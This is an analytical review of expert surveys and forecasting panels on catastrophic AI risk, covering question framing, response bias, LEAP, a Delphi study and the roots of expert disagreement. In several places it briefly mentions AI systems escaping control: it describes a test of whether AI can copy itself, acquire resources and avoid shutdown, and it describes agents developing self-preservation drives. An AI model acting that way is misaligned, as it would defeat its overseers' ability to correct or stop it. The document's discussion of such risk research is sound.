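In 2024, across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. In 2023 the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording. The median for the loss-of-control wording was 10% in both 2022 and 2023.

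The means are a better measure of how much opinion moved. Across all three wordings, the mean was 16.6% in 2023 and 18.2% in 2024. If the 2024 answers were about as spread out as those of 2023, chance differences in who replied could account for a gap of about 1.5 points. Any real increase was small. The 2024 answers are also old for such a fast-moving subject, since they predate the Hugging Face attack and nearly all the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

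### How much the wording matters

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), objects to how the survey frames its questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. A respondent who had never considered the possibility has to put a number on it, and zero can feel overconfident.

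AI Impacts points out that several differently worded questions produced similar medians, which suggests that small changes in wording had little effect on the results. This doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection, since every version mentions extinction and asks for a probability.

Comparing the two types of question in the 2023 data is a better test. When researchers had to divide 100% among five outcomes, they gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad". When they had to give a single probability for extinction or disempowerment, the average under the general wording was 16.2%. The same pool of people answered both, and one would expect the first figure to be higher, because it covers any extremely bad result and assumes that very powerful AI exists. Some respondents may have been thinking of a disaster from weaker AI, or may not have considered disempowerment extremely bad, but that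 seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The simplest explanation is that people give an outcome a higher probability when they consider it alone than when they divide 100% between it and four others. If so, the format of the question nearly doubled the average, although the median was 5% either way.

The loss-of-control wording shows a similar problem. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the mean estimate was 19.4% for the loss-of-control wording and 16.2% for the general one. With this many respondents, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, and the 2022 results differed in the same direction. Psychologists have long known that people judge an event more likely when its description includes a cause. Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference, perhaps because researchers think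 nearly all the danger falls within that period or because they paid little attention to the deadline.

Forecasts of timing vary even more with the wording of the question. In 2024, researchers forecast an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and every *occupation* by 2098. An occupation is mostly a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to defend, and AI Impacts does not claim to know the cause.

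A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues found the largest framing effect, though among college graduates rather than AI researchers. The graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers responded the same way, the 5% median would mean very little.

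Grace doubts that they would, and knows of only one case where this effect has turned up. She also argues that a researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a good reply if people have a number in mind before they see the question. Dietterich's objection is strongest for people who don't, because they may base their number on cues in the question. More persuasively, Grace points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to the other researchers' or somewhat higher. If reflection generally led people to estimates near one in a million, their answers should have been lower.

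Framing therefore affects the exact figures a great deal, so there is little point in arguing about whether researchers "really" believe 5% or 10%. Framing seems much less likely to explain why so many of them gave the danger a substantial probability at all. Grace herself calls the numbers rough estimates, useful mainly because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

### Who answered

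About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers were much more likely to respond than unworried ones, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is.

Grace concedes that AI safety researchers probably are keener to take part, and a few have written to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But there are not many of them, as only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Her best argument is that the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among researchers who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little", which at most meant that it had come up in conversation a few times. It is hard to see why such people would fill in a long questionnaire to promote fears about AI.

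This is strong evidence that activists did not produce the 2023 median, but it also weakens the case for treating the survey as expert opinion on the danger. Someone who can barely remember thinking about a question may answer more from the mood of their field than from knowledge. The respondents' expertise in machine learning is relevant, but many of them are giving a first impression of a problem that also involves politics, biology and war.

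Very few people left after seeing the questions. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried.

She also looked for groups that were less likely to respond. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate. These checks can cover only characteristics the team could look up, such as sex and education, and not the opinions of people who never replied. In 2024 the team invited people who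 declined the survey to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to avoid effects they expected from such research, like support for slowing AI down.

The response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, which makes comparisons between the two rounds less reliable. The average moved by less than two points, and a modest change in who replied could account for that shift.

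Some critics distrust the people who run the survey. Scientific American connects the poll with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has become increasingly concerned with AI as an existential threat. Critics of the movement say this concern distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Respondents might also recognise the organisers and guess what they want to hear. In 2022, Grace sent some invitations with no logo and others with various combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI. Response rates were similar, at 8% to 9% before reminders. By her own account this was not a careful experiment, and it could not show whether the logos attracted different kinds of people. Grace also says that funding for this kind of survey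 has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please donors.

The shortage of respondents from frontier developers is harder to fix. AI Impacts finds respondents through published papers, and companies such as OpenAI now publish less at the six venues. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the survey think these companies' staff are probably underrepresented. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result. Some of the most alarming public estimates come from inside these companies, but people who speak publicly are not a random sample of their colleagues. In 2023, the median estimate was at least 5% among both industry and university researchers, though "industry" includes many firms that do not train frontier models. The survey also largely misses the people who see unreleased systems, who may know the most about whether AI is speeding up its own development.

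### A 3% result and a 25% result

In a larger survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, and the share was about the same in universities and industry. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports this result and gives the answer "Our survey suggests not". This seems at first to contradict the findings above.

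An open question about concerns measures what comes to mind first. A researcher who works on medical images might put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name deepfakes as her main worry, because they are already doing damage. Both surveys would record her views correctly. The 3% therefore doesn't measure how many researchers believe the danger exists, nor does the 10% measure how often they think about it.

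The answers AI Impacts got about everyday concerns fit this explanation. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, but only 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. That share is still far larger than 3%, because AI Impacts supplied the scenario and people could express concern about as many scenarios as they liked. RAI UK also notes that more respondents than the 3% worried about the control or alignment of future AI. Someone who writes "we may not be able to control these systems" without mentioning extinction may share much of the fear behind a 10% estimate.

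Grace considers her survey the more rigorous of the two. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, and she criticises them for apparently excluding 20% of completed questionnaires. Her own team excluded a similar share in its 2024 round, 472 of 2,052 replies (23%), but did so because it had invited those people by mistake. The questions in the two surveys differed so much that even perfect samples would have given different results.

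At the other extreme, 59 leaders in AI safety answered a poll in February 2026. Their median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. These leaders have spent years on the subject, but that is not enough reason to prefer their estimate to the broader survey's. Anyone who studied the arguments and found them weak would be unlikely to build a career in AI safety, let alone lead an organisation devoted to it, so the poll is a poor measure of how persuasive the arguments are to people who study them.

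In the 2023 AI Impacts data, researchers who had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates at most somewhat higher than their colleagues' estimates. If careful thought by itself led people to about 25%, the difference should have been much larger. This rough comparison suggests that much of the gap between the safety leaders and other researchers comes from who goes into AI safety, though the leaders have presumably also learned things that an interested outsider has not. The leaders also answered 14 months later than the 2024 respondents, and events in between may have made them more worried.

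### How fast researchers want AI to advance

Despite their estimates of the danger, respondents to the AI Impacts survey were almost evenly divided on whether AI progress should slow down. The team asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. The year before, the figures were 38%, 27% and 35%. Support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%, although the total share who preferred slower progress barely changed.

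Respondents also had to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally". This removes the most common argument against slowing down, that a less careful rival would take the lead. Even without that worry, only about a third preferred slower progress. A much larger share, 72%, wanted society to prioritise safety research more. Many researchers evidently see such research as a way to reduce the danger without giving up the benefits of faster progress.

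Tech Brew (2025) covered a survey in which four in ten respondents said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29% favoured pushing ahead. The first group can't be compared directly with the 34% who wanted the slower option in AI Impacts' survey, because people who are happy with the current pace can also object to "as quickly as possible".

A stronger result made the news on November 7, 2026, when *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The figures match those of a poll by the news site Cybernews, which is very probably the source. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% of respondents wanted to slow frontier development and 15.7% wanted to suspend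 it temporarily. Together these make 54.9%, though "stopping" is a strong word for a temporary suspension. Another 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

Cybernews polled only 103 people. Even if they had been a random sample of all AI researchers, the margin of error would be about ten points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 65%. The poll included people who had only contributed to preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed), while AI Impacts invites authors from six selective venues. Cybernews also asked what should happen to frontier development, whereas AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. A researcher who builds tools for hospitals could want OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down and still hope the rest of the field speeds up.

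Cybernews ran its poll from October 1 to 9, 2026, a few weeks after Coxon's resignation and less than three months after the Hugging Face attack. Those events probably changed some respondents' minds. In the poll, 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, though a person who puts the chance at 2% might also call it plausible. Asked for the biggest danger of the next ten years, 38% chose misuse and 20% chose misaligned AI. Researchers may well have become keener to slow down since December 2024, but a small poll with a different sample and wording can't show by how much.

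## What forecasting panels and structured expert studies found

The AI Impacts survey records what researchers think at one point in time. They don't see one another's reasons, and nobody tracks each person's accuracy. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly and scores their forecasts. In the Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts could revise their answers over three rounds.

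### How a scored panel works

LEAP is a three-year project that questions AI scientists, people from industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and a sample of the public. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeated questioning may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The small rise in the AI Impacts average between 2023 and 2024, for example, could be explained by a change in who replied. If one panel member answered 5% in January and 10% in June, a change in who replied could not explain the difference.

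A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one person gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 35%. If it happens, their penalties are 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.65² ≈ 0.42. If it doesn't, their penalties are 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.35² ≈ 0.12. Over many questions, the person whose probabilities best match the outcomes gets the lowest total.

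Scoring helps much less with forecasts of catastrophe. Forecasts about 2100 will not resolve for decades, and a single outcome provides little evidence about whether 1% or 5% was the better estimate. The panel has to build its record on questions that resolve sooner. For example, the fourth round, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked about technology companies' valuations and hiring.

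Scored questions also need strict wording, which can exclude closely related events. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

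### Forecasts of a harm event and a global catastrophe

Wave 9, the round of questions from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered harm on two very different scales. The smaller was a harm event with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters often give lower probabilities of extinction than experts do, so their higher figure here suggests that they doubt extreme outcomes more than smaller-scale harm.

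The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the event would happen, if it happens at all. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% forecast that the event will happen implies a chance of approximately 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though this combines medians from separate questions. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. Because the 62% forecast rests largely on infrastructure errors and hacking, it provides little evidence about whether AI systems will take control.

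The larger event was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Here the panel answered separately for slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is still only an assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
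| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For 2050, experts considered the smaller event at least 12 times as likely as the larger one, even if progress is rapid. In their written reasons, they disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to impose protections.

The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe this large from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI-related catastrophes. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. In both scenarios, roughly five percentage points remain for everything else, so almost all the difference between them comes from AI. The division is somewhat artificial, because if a terrorist used AI to design a virus, one forecaster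 might call the result an AI catastrophe and another a pandemic. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine.

Experts also forecast two harms that need not involve deaths. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. Experts also gave about a 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. LEAP's two main thresholds don't include political harm, but the Delphi study's threshold does.

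Medians also leave out a great deal of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's early forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. It also found that most forecasts predicted much slower progress than AI company leaders, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent, so the panel does not simply repeat the industry's expectations.

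### Why the gap between scenarios is not proof that speed causes the risk

For 2050 and 2100, the median expert considered a global catastrophe five times as likely after rapid AI progress as after slow progress. The institute says that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk, which is a weaker claim than that slowing AI down would cut the risk by 80%.

A conditional forecast is what someone would expect on learning that the condition had come true. A forecaster who learned that AI had matched the best humans by 2030 would also infer other things about that world, such as that regulation had probably been weak and competition between developers fierce. Either could make a catastrophe more likely even if the speed of progress itself made no difference.

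An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 11% where regulation is weak and 1% where it is strong, however fast AI advances. Suppose also that regulation is weak in nine out of ten worlds with rapid progress, but in only one out of ten with slow progress. The risk is then:

- with rapid progress, 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%
- with slow progress, 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

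If speed had no effect on the risk, a policy that slowed AI without strengthening regulation would not reduce it. I have no evidence that the experts reasoned this way, but the ratio of the panel's figures for 2100 doesn't by itself rule it out.

The rapid scenario specifies both how capable AI is in 2030 and how quickly it got there. If experts were worried only about capability, the two forecasts should move closer together over the century as AI in the slow scenario catches up. The ratio between them falls from about 12 in 2030 to 5 in 2050, but is still 5 in 2100. Unless experts think that AI in the slow scenario would never catch up, they seem to believe that a slower path is safer in itself. Their written reasons support this reading, since optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This causal argument is plausible, but the ratio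 is not evidence that it is correct.

An overall forecast also depends on how likely each scenario is, which LEAP didn't measure directly. No official body will announce in 2030 that progress was "rapid", so the institute asked a question it could score, which was what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description in December 2030. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. As a reader commented on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, such answers don't seem to be probabilities. Someone certain that progress will be slow could still answer 23% if she expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid.

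For example, a person who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance would put the overall risk by 2100 at 4%. This example omits LEAP's moderate scenario.

### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts in 37 countries and required each to have at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. University researchers were the largest group, and only nine participants said they worked for a frontier AI company. Each expert assessed only the kinds of risk they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 experts contributed to each estimate.

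In September 2025, the experts divided 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and could explain their answers. In October and November, they saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments from other participants, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous, and reading the comments can resolve disagreements that arise only because people interpret a definition differently. But a group can converge on a wrong answer, and unlike LEAP, the study did not score its participants.

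The experts judged two scenarios. Under business as usual, companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In the mitigation scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks. The researchers kept this description short to avoid steering the answers, so the experts may have imagined different measures, from a few voluntary standards to strict laws.

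Assuming business as usual, experts gave 18 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. This category covers AI systems with skills, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% shows how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts, not how likely the experts are to be right.

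The order of the leading risks is uncertain because their intervals overlap. The count of 18 is also uncertain. False information is one of the 18 at 12.8%, but its interval extends below 10%, to 8.9%. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference point and warn that small changes to the harm scale could move a risk across it.

With mitigation, every risk fell, but five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). The rest were still at 5% or more.

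The experts may have overestimated the risks. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and each expert was judging the dangers of their own specialty. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

### Competition as a risk of its own

One of the 24 risks was competition, which the study defines as AI developers or "state-like actors" racing to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe systems. The 68 experts who assessed this risk put the probability of catastrophe at 16.6% on average, with an interval of 12.0% to 21.6%. They rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5 on average, the same as the rating for dangerous capabilities.

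Competition harms people indirectly. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". The 16.6% is best understood as the chance of a catastrophe that competition contributes to.

One expert expected companies to release models even when their own staff thought serious harm was likely, as car and chemical companies had done with their products. The expert argued that the pressure would be stronger in AI because the winner may take everything. Another raised their estimate after reading the other comments and concluding that competition could lead to disaster in several ways, including cut corners on safety and an unwise push into recursive self-improvement. A third pointed out that competition also weakens those meant to restrain it, because large developers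 lobby for deregulation.

One of the more hopeful experts thought developers could reduce competition among themselves quite easily, since none of them wants an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the public backlash that would follow. They could set up a jointly owned insurance company, use it to police one another and share safety research. The expert was less confident about competition between countries.

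The experts expected mitigation to reduce this risk proportionally more than the other leading risks. Their estimated probability of catastrophe fell from 16.6% to 7%, a 58% reduction, compared with 44% for dangerous capabilities. Perhaps they think rules and modest coordination can restrain a race more easily than they can make a dangerous system safe. But Saeri and colleagues say their study design cannot show why some risks fell more than others, and the experts may have had different measures in mind.

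Experts in the study also held general-purpose AI developers and governments most responsible for the risks, and considered users and the public most vulnerable to them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* connects this to competition. A developer that slows down to invest in safety falls behind its competitors, while everyone shares the benefit.

### Comparing the two studies

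The table compares the main results. Cells with several values list them in the same order across each row. "Delphi threshold" means more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

| Probability | Threshold | Horizon | Condition | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% / 62% / 70% | 50 deaths or $100 billion | End of 2050 | None | Public / median expert / median superforecaster, LEAP |
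| 0.08% / 1% / 2% | AI-related death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Slow progress by 2030 | Median expert, LEAP |
| 1% / 5% / 10% | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 | Median expert, LEAP |
| 15% | Same death toll, any cause | 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 | Median expert, LEAP |
| 21.5% / 12% | Delphi threshold, dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | Business as usual / mitigation | Expert average, Delphi |
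| 21.0% / 12% | Delphi threshold, weapons and cyberattacks | Late 2030 | Business as usual / mitigation | Expert average, Delphi |
| 18.0% / 11% | Delphi threshold, power centralisation | Late 2030 | Business as usual / mitigation | Expert average, Delphi |
| 16.6% / 7% | Delphi threshold, competition | Late 2030 | Business as usual / mitigation | Expert average, Delphi |

The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is more than 20 times the highest LEAP figure for a global catastrophe by 2030. Much of this gap must come from the difference in thresholds, since LEAP's definition of a catastrophe requires over 800 million deaths.

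The comparison with LEAP's smaller event is more puzzling. LEAP's experts implied a chance of about 16% that AI would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from a single kind of risk by late 2030, even though their death threshold was far higher and their financial threshold was the same. Their figure was higher partly because the Delphi study counted intangible harm and reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reported medians. The Delphi experts also had to assume that nobody would take new measures. They may also have been more worried than LEAP's experts.

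The $100 billion criterion probably accounts for much of the Delphi probability. LEAP asked about an event, whereas the Delphi study asked about harm over five years, so $20 billion a year could be enough. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. One participant noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, that would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

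The results with mitigation also suggest that many experts were not thinking mainly of deaths. Experts gave environmental harm the same 12% chance of causing a catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks, and it is hard to see how data centres would kill a million people by 2030. The study did not ask about deaths, money and intangible harm separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed. MIT argues that most frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That is surely right for a million deaths, but less obviously right for $100 billion in losses spread across the world economy.

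It would also be a mistake to combine the 24 risks into one total, because they overlap. If a developer rushed out a model that helped terrorists build a biological weapon, the same disaster could count under competition, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Adding up 18 probabilities of at least 10% gives at least 180%, which is impossible. Treating those risks as independent gives at least an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) that one or more comes true, but they are far from independent. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against reading their results as a sign that it is high.

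Press reports have made the study's forecasts sound deadlier than they are. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with one-in-five odds that, within five years, AI will acquire dangerous weapons skills or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". Readers who stop there will think the experts were forecasting deaths, but the full definition of catastrophe, given further down in the article, also includes financial loss and the collapse of democracy. The 21.5% figure is the chance of a catastrophe resulting from dangerous capabilities, not the chance that AI gains them.

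Neither study directly estimates how likely AI is to kill a million people, and LEAP gives only wide limits. If its experts are consistent, their probability for 2050 should be at least the 1% to 5%, depending on the scenario, that they gave to the death of a tenth of humanity, and at most the 62% they gave to the smaller event.

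## Why experts disagree, and how accurate such forecasts have been

Estimates of the risk range from almost zero to near certainty. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun puts it below 1%. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60% to 80%. Others thought the evidence for such a disaster was very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

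Different definitions explain part of the disagreement, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. Perhaps one side hasn't understood the other's arguments, or the two sides expect different things to happen in the next few years. Researchers have tested both explanations.

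### Tool or agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked at whether sceptics know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements, which Field had drawn from objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

The answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Many respondents didn't fit neatly into either cluster. For instance, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic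 risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Many respondents did not know basic ideas from AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the field's terms were less likely to see AI as a tool. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

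That may be true, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowing about it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. There were at most ten of them, but only about 23 respondents knew the term well or fairly well, so a few fellows could account for much of the correlation.

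Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts' effects. If ignorance were the main obstacle, a good introduction should have changed opinions more, although five minutes of reading is a mild intervention and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

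### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave the two sides much more time in an adversarial collaboration it ran in April and May 2023. In this format, opponents must describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the result.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists, whom it expected to put it above 10%. Because the institute selected people who disagreed, the starting gap doesn't show how opinion divides in the field. Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise the opponent's position. The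 median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Unlike the AI Impacts question, this definition doesn't count disempowerment alone.

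| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Debate explained little of the small convergence between the groups. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring. Another had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, which the definition did not cover.

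Misunderstanding does not explain the gap either. At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. This shows that two people can know the same arguments and still give estimates that differ a hundredfold. The result doesn't refute Field's suggestion about ordinary machine-learning researchers, because these participants were patient and the institute paid them for their time.

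### What would change their minds

If the groups expected different things by 2030, events would eventually settle their disagreement. The participants and the institute came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift beliefs about 2100. They also drew on a parallel project in which experts linked such questions into simple probability networks. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes that project. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

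Part of this disappointing result follows from arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she now says 0.1%, she can give at most a 10% chance to later saying 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. She can therefore expect her estimate to move very little on average, even if one particular discovery would change it a lot.

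The sceptics did name such discoveries. They put little weight on theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 comes closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023, although OpenAI could still switch its agents off. Asking the same 22 people again would be worthwhile.

Some of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 (the median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of at least one severe outcome within the next thousand years,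 such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery.

The groups' estimates did not converge in the same way when the outcome was less extreme. Their median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 1% and 32%. The groups also differed on how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

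Behind these disputes was a disagreement about which outcome is the default. The sceptics started from a world that usually changes slowly, where many separate things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents once humans arrived, and one of them argued that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose extinction requires ten independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met. Its probability is then 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, which happens to be the sceptics' starting median. If survival requires those ten conditions instead, the probability of extinction is about 99.9%. Real conditions are not independent and do not all have even odds, but the example shows how people who accept the same list of uncertainties can reach estimates near LeCun's or near Yampolskiy's.

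### An hour at Harvard

People who haven't yet settled on a default position are easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The event lasted about an hour. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions.

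Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, although 61% of people chose the same band both times. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

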